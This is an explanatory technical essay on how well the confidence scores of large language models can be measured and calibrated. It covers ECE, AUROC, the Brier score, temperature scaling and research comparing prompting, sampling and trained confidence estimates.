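# Language model confidence: how well prompting and sampling measure it

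## What calibrated confidence means and how it is measured

A language model's confidence in an answer is a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the answer is correct. People who rely on these models for medical or legal questions need this number because a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. Researchers have three main ways to get it without further training. They can read the likelihood that the model assigns to its own text. They can prompt the model to state a percentage, or ask it whether a given answer is correct and measure the probability it puts on "true", which is called P(True). Or they can sample many answers to the same question and count how often the answers agree.

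Researchers disagree about how far to trust these numbers. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) argued that prompting alone is not enough and that models need training on graded answers. They were responding to earlier findings that capable models give usable probabilities when asked carefully. Some of the disagreement arises because researchers are measuring different things.

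### Tokens, base models and post-training

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score (a "logit") for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a longer text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

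A base model has only been through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using examples of good responses, people's preferences between responses, or rewards for completing tasks. Brom and Weigang (2026) point out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that neither stage requires the probability a model states for an answer to match how often such answers are right. Pre-training should still push the probabilities of individual tokens towards their true frequencies. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) therefore distinguish next-token calibration from semantic calibration, which concerns whether answers to questions are right and is the kind users care about.

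### Calibration and its error

Confidence is calibrated when it matches frequency. Given 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, one expects 80 of them to be correct, in the example Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Formally, for every confidence level p,

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p.

Calibration is a property of a group of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it cannot show that 80% was the appropriate confidence for it. Calibration also depends on the set of questions, and a model that is calibrated on trivia may be badly calibrated on tax law.

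The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts n answers into M bins by confidence, finds the share of correct answers in each bin, acc(Bₘ), and the average confidence in it, conf(Bₘ), and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers it holds:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers, is 0.1. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.

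ECE is easy to read, but it has known defects. Its value depends on how many bins the evaluator chooses and where the edges fall, and it comes out too high when there are few answers per bin. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Because ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, it also doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

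### Why calibration is not enough

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 0.6 confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which answers to believe, because it lacks discrimination, the tendency of correct answers to get higher confidence than incorrect ones.

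The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as one half. Confidence scores unrelated to correctness have an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that rank every correct answer above every incorrect one have an AUROC of 1.

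The two properties can still differ widely in a slightly less extreme case than the constant score. Suppose that out of 200 answers, half have 55% confidence and are right 55% of the time, and half have 65% confidence and are right 65% of the time.

| Confidence | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55 | 45 |
| 65% | 65 | 35 |

Both gaps are zero, so the ECE is 0. To compute the AUROC, we pair each of the 120 correct answers with each of the 80 incorrect ones, which gives 9,600 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 65 × 45 = 2,925 pairs, and the two answers tie in 55 × 45 + 65 × 35 = 4,750. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (2,925 + 2,375) / 9,600, or about 0.55. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are barely better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

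A model can also have a perfect AUROC and a very poor ECE. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that gave 2% to every correct answer and 1% to every incorrect one would have an AUROC of 1. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because the percentages that models write out are often on the wrong scale, and because agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few coarse values. But AUROC doesn't show whether answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, which matters to someone weighing that chance against the consequences of being wrong.

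### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score takes both properties into account. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a baseline of 0.1875, the average score of someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time.

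According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950 because he wanted one that a dishonest forecaster could not game. If the true chance of being correct is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q, so an honest report gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. A scoring rule is "proper" if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and "strictly proper" if every other report has a worse one.

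Reasonable-looking scores can fail this test. If the penalty were the difference |p − y| instead of its square, a forecaster with a 70% chance of being right would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, and so would do best by exaggerating. ECE is not a proper score either, because a forecaster can bring it to zero by reporting the average success rate on every question.

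Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, −log p, where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Pre-training minimises this score over next tokens, which is why we expect base models to be reasonably calibrated token by token.

The Brier score equals a calibration penalty, minus a reward for separating likely successes from likely failures, plus a term fixed by the overall success rate. For the 200 answers above, these parts are 0, 0.0025 and 0.24, which gives a score of 0.2375. Reporting 60% for every answer would have scored 0.24, so correctly distinguishing the 55% answers from the 65% answers improved the score by only 0.0025.

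### What temperature scaling can and cannot repair

If a model is overconfident in a regular way, an evaluator can correct the numbers afterwards. The most common correction is temperature scaling. It divides every logit z by one constant T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. The evaluator takes a set of questions with known answers, held back for the purpose, and picks the T that gives the best logarithmic score on them. The model itself stays as it was, and so does its top choice on each question. (Users of chatbots and programming interfaces may know "temperature" as a setting for how varied the output is. The formula is the same, but there a person sets the value by hand, with no reference to correct answers.)

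The method works surprisingly well given that it has only one adjustable number. Guo and colleagues tested it on image and document classifiers, and it reduced the ECE of one deep image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Temperature scaling mostly cannot change how answers rank by confidence. Suppose the model in the 200-answer example had reported 90% and 95% where it should have reported 55% and 65%. If we treat right and wrong as the two options, the best temperature is about 6, which turns the reports into roughly 59% and 62%. The table compares these results with the other cases.

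| Confidence reported on the same 200 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 55% and 65% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.238 |
| 90% and 95% | 0.325 | 0.55 | 0.344 |
| 90% and 95%, after temperature scaling | 0.035 | 0.55 | 0.239 |
| 100% if correct, 0% if not | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Scaling removes nearly all of the calibration error but does not change the AUROC. No correction that preserves the order of the scores can change it.

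When questions have more than two options, temperature scaling can change how they rank by confidence. For example, a model might split one question 0.51 to 0.49 between two options, and on another give its top answer 0.72 and the other three about 0.09 each. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become roughly 0.50 and 0.48, so the first question now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, discuss this effect and judge it minor. In their tests on three image classifiers, temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but barely changed how well errors could be filtered out. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the answers, helped most.

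### Answering only when confident

That filtering ability matters for selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions answered, but is meant to raise accuracy on those questions. In the 55/65 example, answering only the questions with 65% confidence halves the coverage and cuts the error rate from 40% to 35%. It also leaves out 55 of the 120 questions the model would have answered correctly. If the model's confidence had ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, it could have answered 60% of the questions with no errors.

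The example is artificial, but with realistic scores, reducing errors also means discarding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, which they consider typical of factual question answering. Reducing its error rate to 5% required discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

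Recalibration can reduce calibration error without helping a model choose which questions to answer. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, measured token-probability confidence on a multiple-choice exam in English and 16 African languages. The AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. If a model had to keep to its English error rate, it could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Recalibrating each language separately reduced the ECE but did not change that share.

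Calibration still helps in choosing the threshold, but the chosen threshold can miss its accuracy target. Brom and Weigang studied models that return a probability for each of several options supplied by the caller. They set thresholds meant to guarantee a certain accuracy among accepted answers. The guarantee failed in 147 of 190 evaluations when they chose the threshold that met the target on a sample, but held in all 190 when they added a statistical safety margin. For one commercial model, a threshold tuned on English to give 95% accuracy reached that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

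### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Most of the cleaner results in this field come from multiple-choice tests, because confidence and correctness are easy to measure when the answer is a single token, a letter from A to D. The evaluator reads the probabilities of the four letters, rescales them to sum to 1 to get a confidence for each option, and grades the answer by comparing its letter with the correct one. Models can favour a position in the list, so Grimbly asked each question several times, moving the options so that each appeared in every position.

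Open-ended questions, which the model answers in free text, have no such short list. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all mean the same thing, but the model has to divide its probability among them, so it could be certain of the fact and still give each answer a low probability. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to adding a synonym of one option to a multiple-choice test, where a sensible model would split its probability between the two. Length also tends to lower an answer's probability, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is after adjusting for its length, doesn't account for paraphrases. Semantic entropy does, by grouping sampled answers that share a meaning before measuring how much they vary.

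At this scale, another program normally decides whether a free-text answer is correct. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports substantial disagreement between common automatic graders, including two families that count overlapping words and a language model acting as judge. The choice of grader could change which confidence methods ranked highest. Random grading mistakes pull a measured AUROC towards 0.5. Mistakes that correlate with the confidence score are worse, as *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) explains. If a grader tends to mark long answers wrong and a confidence score also falls with length, the measured AUROC will overstate how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A difference of a few hundredths in AUROC between two methods on open-ended questions may therefore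 reflect the grader as much as the methods.

### Which methods count as black-box

Papers disagree about what "black-box" means. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) call a method black-box if it needs only a model's outputs and no training. They count token probabilities as outputs, and note that sampling can approximate them where a provider withholds them. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues class token-probability methods as white-box because they need access to a model's internals. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), also classes them as white-box. Usage varies even between papers that share an author, since Sanyam Kapoor co-wrote both the 2024 paper and *Confidence Bench*. The wider definition of black-box suits the question of whether a model needs training before its confidence is any good. The narrower one matters to customers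 of a closed model, whose provider may not show token probabilities, leaving only sampling and asking the model for its confidence.

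## The case that models must be taught to estimate their confidence

In 2023, users of GPT-4 could get a confidence score only by prompting or sampling, because its interface showed no token probabilities. Xiong, Hu and colleagues ran an early and fairly broad test of both methods in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). The results were discouraging, and a year later Kapoor and colleagues drew on them to argue for training models to estimate their confidence.

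### Asking the models of 2023

Xiong and colleagues tested five models on eight datasets covering common sense, arithmetic, symbolic puzzles, law and business ethics. In the simplest prompt, they asked the model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. Four other prompts were based on human habits. In the first, they told the model to reason step by step before answering. In the second, they asked for its confidence in each step and multiplied these together. In the third, they asked for several guesses with a probability for each. In the fourth, they showed the model its own answer in a new conversation and asked how likely it was to be correct.

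With the plainest prompt, the averages over the eight datasets were:

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

Most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether the answer was right or wrong. GPT-4 did best on both measures, but its stated confidences separated correct from incorrect answers only modestly better than chance.

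Much of the fall in ECE from GPT-3 to GPT-4 could come from higher accuracy alone, rather than from growing self-knowledge. If a model reports about 90% confidence on every question, its ECE is roughly 0.9 minus its accuracy, so it shrinks as the model gets more questions right. Step-by-step reasoning had this effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 28% to 80% and its ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55. With the same prompt, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the problems right and reported 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was therefore equal to its error rate, 0.064, even though its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

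No prompt worked best in every case. Asking for several guesses worked best on GPT-3.5, while judging the answer in a fresh conversation gave the most consistent gains on GPT-4. Telling ChatGPT that it was "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT" made almost no difference; the ECE was 0.27 with one and 0.28 with the other. Sampling helped more, with agreement among five answers giving GPT-3.5 an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for a single stated confidence.

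Access to token probabilities would not have solved the problem. Xiong and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-3, which did expose token probabilities, and found an AUROC of 0.522 for stated confidence and 0.605 for token probabilities.

### Why likelihood misleads in free text

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and the model assigns these probabilities to four replies: "Paris" 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.2, "The capital is Paris" 0.2 and "Lyon" 0.2. The first three replies mean the same thing, so the model's confidence in Paris is 0.8. Measuring confidence by the probability of the most likely reply would give only 0.4.

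A fixed correction cannot repair this, because the shortfall depends on how many ways there are to phrase the answer. Suppose that on another question the model splits its probability evenly between "1912" and "1913", giving each 0.5. Both then rank above "Paris", although the model is far less sure of the year than of the capital. "It's Paris" and "Lyon" also get the same score on the first question.

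*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem three years before the Kapoor paper. The title refers to different wordings ("surface forms") of one idea competing for a fixed amount of probability. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America and correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability, because the rare wording has a low probability whatever the question.

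Their remedy was to divide the probability of each option, given the question, by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". This keeps an option from scoring lower just because its wording is rare. On one set of science questions, choosing the option with the highest ratio instead of the most probable string raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33% to 58%. The method suits tests that list their options, but it doesn't supply a confidence for free text, since the result is a ratio and can exceed 1.

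The true probability of a free-text answer is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible phrasings. *Calibration-Tuning* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper that preceded their main one, gives a medical example. A model writes that a patient with numbness on one side and degraded vision has probably suffered a stroke, a sentence with a probability of 0.2%. That figure is almost useless as a measure of the probability the model assigns to a stroke, because countless other sentences express the same diagnosis and nobody can list them all.

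Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, which makes probability a worse measure of confidence. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.60 and a forty-token answer only 0.13. When GPT-3 wrote out its reasoning on the maths problems, it got 52.3% of them right, and using the probability of the whole response as its confidence gave an ECE of 0.523. The two figures match because the product of so many token probabilities was practically zero for every response, so the gap between confidence and accuracy equalled the accuracy.

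Perplexity is the usual attempt to remove the effect of length. For a text s of N tokens, the standard formula is

PPL(s) = exp( −(1/N) × Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so its lowest possible value is 1. Token probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 have a geometric mean of about 0.71, which gives a perplexity of about 1.41. Kapoor and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which gives the geometric mean itself, 0.71. The geometric mean rises with likelihood while perplexity falls, so reversing one ranking of answers gives the other, and the AUROC need not change.

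The ten-token and forty-token answers above have the same perplexity, as they should. But averaging over tokens means that easy words can hide the model's uncertainty about the word that matters. Suppose a model replies "Lyon" with a probability of 0.2, which gives a perplexity of 5. If it instead replies "The capital of France is Lyon", with 0.95 on each of the first five words and 0.2 on the last, the perplexity drops to about 1.4. The model is just as unsure of the city, but the longer reply looks much more confident. Xiong and colleagues made a related point with the sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false although each word follows naturally from the one before.

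*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias in translation, summarisation and maths, using Llama 3.1 8B. Uncertainty based on the probability of the whole text rose with length, while uncertainty based on perplexity fell. The quality of the translations hardly varied with their length, so both trends were measurement errors in that task. In maths, longer solutions were more often wrong, so uncertainty based on perplexity fell when it should have risen.

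### How P(True) and stated confidence work

In principle, prompting avoids both problems because the model assesses the answer as a whole. Kapoor and colleagues tested two forms of prompting.

For P(True), the program shows the model the question and the proposed answer, followed by "True/False:", and reads the probabilities of the two possible continuations:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

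If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, P(True) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, which ignores the 0.2 the model put on other tokens. The verdict takes one token however long the answer is, and a correct answer can score as high in an odd wording as in a common one. The method still needs token probabilities.

Measuring a model's stated confidence requires only its text output. The researchers had the model answer the question, then asked it to give the probability that its answer was correct, using only a number between 0.0 and 1.0. A program converted the reply into a number. Asking in two steps let them reuse stored answers. Other researchers had proposed prompts with several guesses or more stages, but Kapoor and colleagues found that none was consistently better.

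Both methods assume that a model can judge answers with some reliability, but neither teaches it to do so. The paper questioned this assumption, partly because models learn from human writers, who are often badly calibrated themselves.

### The comparison on open-ended questions

To test these methods in something like a chatbot setting, Kapoor and colleagues removed the answer options from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. The model had to write its own answer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether it matched the correct option in meaning. They tested Meta's LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 models and Mistral 7B, and plotted the quality of each model's confidence against its accuracy.

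On the original multiple-choice exam, the probability a model gave its chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones better in more accurate models. On the open-ended version, perplexity was generally a poor guide to correctness, and it was no better a guide in more accurate models.

Prompting didn't do much better. As the models became more accurate, the ECE stayed roughly flat and the AUROC rose slightly. Even the best prompted model fell well short of LLaMA-2 7B, the weakest of the models the researchers had trained on graded answers. They concluded that black-box methods "scale slowly, or not at all" with the model's ability.

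In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, taking the probability of the answer's letter as the confidence. Across models, AUROC correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.83), but calibration error did not (r = −0.21). Kapoor and colleagues cited an early version of this study when they wrote that the calibration of option probabilities appears to improve with accuracy, but the October 2024 version reported that only discrimination improves.

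| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Mixtral is an exception to the trend, and fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link between accuracy and calibration. Still, the two sets of results agree, because Kapoor and colleagues plotted AUROC in their multiple-choice comparison. The option probabilities of more accurate models ranked answers better, but these results give no good evidence that the probabilities were closer to the true frequencies.

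A smaller test applied P(True) to code instead of exam questions. The researchers had three models write programs for 62 easy coding problems and ran each program against test cases. Before measuring calibration, they applied temperature scaling fitted on other kinds of question. Mistral 7B solved 27% of the problems with an ECE of 0.70, so it must have rated many failed programs as very likely correct. Its AUROC was 0.66, and that of its instruction-tuned version was 0.47, slightly below chance. LLaMA-2 7B had an AUROC of 0.57, but it solved only two problems (3.2%), too few to judge how well P(True) ranked its programs.

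In the paper's results, prompting for stated confidence gave about as good discrimination as the weaker of the trained methods, but calibration remained bad even after temperature scaling. Sampling ten answers gave good calibration but weak discrimination. These results don't fully support the blanket claim that black-box methods fail, because each method failed on a different measure.

### How well the evidence holds up

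The open-ended results all depend on GPT-3.5's grading. To check it, Kapoor and colleagues graded one model's answers in five subjects themselves. The accuracy based on GPT-3.5's grades differed from theirs by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by 14.8 points in both anatomy and elementary maths. GPT-4 was closer, at 4.5 points, but they chose GPT-3.5 for speed and cost. Searching the response for the correct answer as a string was much worse, at 16.8 points.

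An 8.7-point error in accuracy matters for calibration. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the error shifts the ECE by 0.087. The check may also have missed some grading errors, because it compared only totals. If a grader wrongly passed ten answers and wrongly failed ten others, the measured accuracy would still be correct.

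Grading errors also blur the contrast between the two formats, since they tend to lower the AUROC on free text but not on multiple-choice questions. They could therefore explain some of perplexity's poor results. I doubt they explain most of them, since the trained models were scored by the same grader and did much better. However, those models were trained on grades from GPT-3.5, so they may have learned some of its grading habits along with a sense of what is correct. A language model was still a sensible choice of grader. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* compared seven automatic graders with human judgements on 450 answers and found that language-model judges agreed with people best, though it recommended checking them against people on each new task.

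Removing the options may also have left some questions with more than one correct answer. A sample prompt in the workshop paper, as printed, asks which of the following is an accurate statement about arthropods but lists no statements. The expected answer is that they have an open circulatory system with a dorsal heart. A model could give a different true statement, report high confidence and be marked wrong. Questions like this would make any confidence method look overconfident.

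When the program could not find a probability in a model's reply, the researchers recorded a confidence of 0.5. They noted that larger models follow the requested format more reliably, so this rule mostly affects smaller models, and it can make them look better calibrated than they are. For example, a small model that is right 40% of the time and states 90% whenever it replies properly should have an ECE of 0.50. If 30% of its replies are malformed, regardless of whether the answer is right, those answers get a confidence of 0.5, which is only 0.1 above their accuracy, and the ECE falls to 0.38. A larger model that is right half the time, also states 90% and never breaks the format would have an ECE of 0.40, so it would score slightly worse despite being better calibrated. The rule could therefore hide a real improvement with size, although it would affect only stated confidence and not P(True).

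It is also hard to say how much of the benefit came from training and how much from asking a better question. The workshop paper's figures for one model, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 7B answering multiple-choice questions, help separate the two. The model's ECE was 0.227 when Kapoor and colleagues read the probability of the option letter, 0.153 when they asked the model whether its answer was correct, and 0.121 after they trained it to answer that question. About 70% of the total improvement came from asking the question, before any calibration training. They tried only one format for the question and acknowledged that better prompts would probably improve calibration significantly.

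The most serious limitation is the choice of models. The LLaMA and Mistral models in the main comparison date from 2023 and 2024, have at most 70 billion parameters and are weak by today's standards. The nearly flat line through their results is weak evidence about far more capable models. Even then, the strongest model in each of the other two studies was also the best at ranking its answers. This was GPT-4 in the tests of stated confidence and GPT-4 Turbo in the tests of option probabilities. The choice of models matters less for the argument about phrasing, which doesn't depend on how capable a model is.

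## The case that capable models can simply be asked

Some researchers think a capable model already has most of the information it needs to judge an answer. It has learned which claims fit together and which questions are hard, so it should give a useful probability when someone asks in the right form. On this view, the poor results of 2023 and 2024 mostly reflect weak models and badly chosen prompts, and training on graded answers is optional.

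### Judging their own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four Anthropic base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. It began with lettered multiple-choice questions from BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tests. The largest models gave the options well-calibrated probabilities, and calibration improved with model size. Calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", so the good results depended on having concrete options to compare.

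They then applied P(True) to free-text answers. Each model answered trivia questions, did arithmetic and grade-school maths, supplied the missing last word of a passage and wrote short Python programs, then judged its own answers. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 solved examples made it reasonably calibrated but did little for AUROC.

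It also helped to show the model five answers it had sampled for the same question before asking it to judge one answer. A model judging whether James Monroe was the third US president, for example, might see Thomas Jefferson twice in the list, along with John Adams and George Washington. The list helped considerably on short answers but less on maths solutions and code.

Larger models were better at judging their own answers in almost every case. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were more often correct than answers in general, and this gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues inferred that the ability to check answers was improving faster than the ability to produce them. But models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models, possibly because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible.

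### Predicting success before answering

P(True) concerns a particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues also studied P(IK) ("I know"), the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated from the question alone.

Unlike P(True), P(IK) required training. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, graded them and trained the model, through an extra output, to predict the share that were correct. They also considered training the model to write its prediction as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major benefit. The table gives the AUROC of the 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia alone and on four kinds of task.

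| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing last word | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Grade-school maths (never trained on) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Some of the skill carried over to new tasks, although calibration on them was often poor. P(IK) also responded sensibly to new information. It rose from 18% to 78% on an obscure question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013 when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article in the prompt.

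To check whether P(IK) only measures how hard a question is for any model, the researchers compared two models of the same size trained on different data. On questions that only the first model got right, its average P(IK) was 0.46 and the second model's was 0.41. On questions that only the second got right, the first model's average was 0.41 and the second's was 0.48. P(IK) therefore partly reflected each model's own abilities, but the differences were small. This result only partly supports the case for asking, because the researchers had to train the models to produce P(IK).

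### Asking after post-training

By 2023 most people were using models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that rewards responses people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues had briefly tested such a model and found its option probabilities badly miscalibrated, though setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked these models to state their confidence instead.

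Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and both figures are accurate. If people usually prefer the first answer, training pushes its probability towards 1, because giving it every time earns the most reward. That probability then no longer reflects the model's uncertainty. The model may still be able to write "70%" when asked how confident it is, since the stated figure is a separate piece of text. Tian and colleagues found that models often could do this, but didn't establish why some did it much better than others.

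Their plainest prompt asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct, and nothing else. Another asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the guess rated most probable. They took this idea from psychology research, which found that considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. The questions came from TriviaQA, from a set of science exam questions called SciQ, and from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

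Many of these models did not expose token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated an answer's probability from its share of ten samples, counting equivalent wordings together. Their baseline was therefore a form of sample agreement. The table shows ECE for three of the five models. (The paper's definition of ECE mentions squared errors, so these figures may not be comparable with those from other studies.)

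| Model and method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, share of ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| GPT-3.5, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| GPT-3.5, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, share of ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Claude 2, share of ten samples | 0.089 | 0.181 | 0.409 |
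| Claude 2, one guess | 0.072 | 0.204 | 0.345 |
| Claude 2, four guesses | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.274 |

The paper's best-known result is that stated confidence often cuts ECE by about 50% relative to the model's own probabilities. Outside TriviaQA, a reduction that large depended on asking for several guesses. With four guesses, GPT-4's ECE was 47% lower than the baseline on TriviaQA, 74% lower on SciQ and 56% lower on TruthfulQA. With one guess, it was 69% lower on TriviaQA, 8% lower on SciQ and 21% lower on TruthfulQA.

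Ranking improved less. Tian and colleagues measured it by averaging accuracy over all levels of coverage, from answering only the questions on which the model was most confident to answering all of them. With four guesses, GPT-4 scored 0.959 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.950 for the baseline, and 0.815 on SciQ, compared with 0.820. Only TruthfulQA showed a clear gain, from 0.462 to 0.619.

Small changes to the procedure also affected calibration. When GPT-3.5 gave one guess and then stated its confidence in a second message, its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.131, almost twice the 0.068 it had when it gave both in one message. Kapoor and colleagues used the two-message form in the tests that led them to recommend training, so they may have underestimated how well a better prompt could work.

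### Reasoning before stating a number

Asking GPT-3.5 to explain its reasoning did not improve its calibration in Tian and colleagues' tests. Later reasoning models, by contrast, are trained to write a long chain of working before they answer, in which they may try an idea, express doubt about it and go back.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary assistants from the same model families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model was given 1,000 questions from each of six sets. For each question, it worked out an answer, assessed its confidence and picked one of ten labelled ranges, from "almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

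By the paper's count, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons, although the full tables contain one more exception, on ECE. Higher accuracy doesn't explain the gains on trivia. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model, got 82.4% of the TriviaQA questions right, and its non-reasoning counterpart got 81.4%. But GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.084 and 0.675 for its counterpart.

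To find out which part of the reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues took the working of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and removed one element at a time. They used GPT-4.1 to edit out expressions of doubt or explorations of other answers, and then had the original model state its answer and confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Reasoning shown to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
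| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives raised ECE the most, to slightly above its level with no reasoning. Removing the explicit assessment of confidence had little effect. This suggests that considering other answers improves the model's calibration, while thinking about its own certainty adds little. This would also explain why sampled alternatives helped Kadavath's models and why asking for four guesses helped Tian's. It may also explain why GPT-3.5 gained nothing from explaining itself, since briefly justifying one answer involves little consideration of the others.

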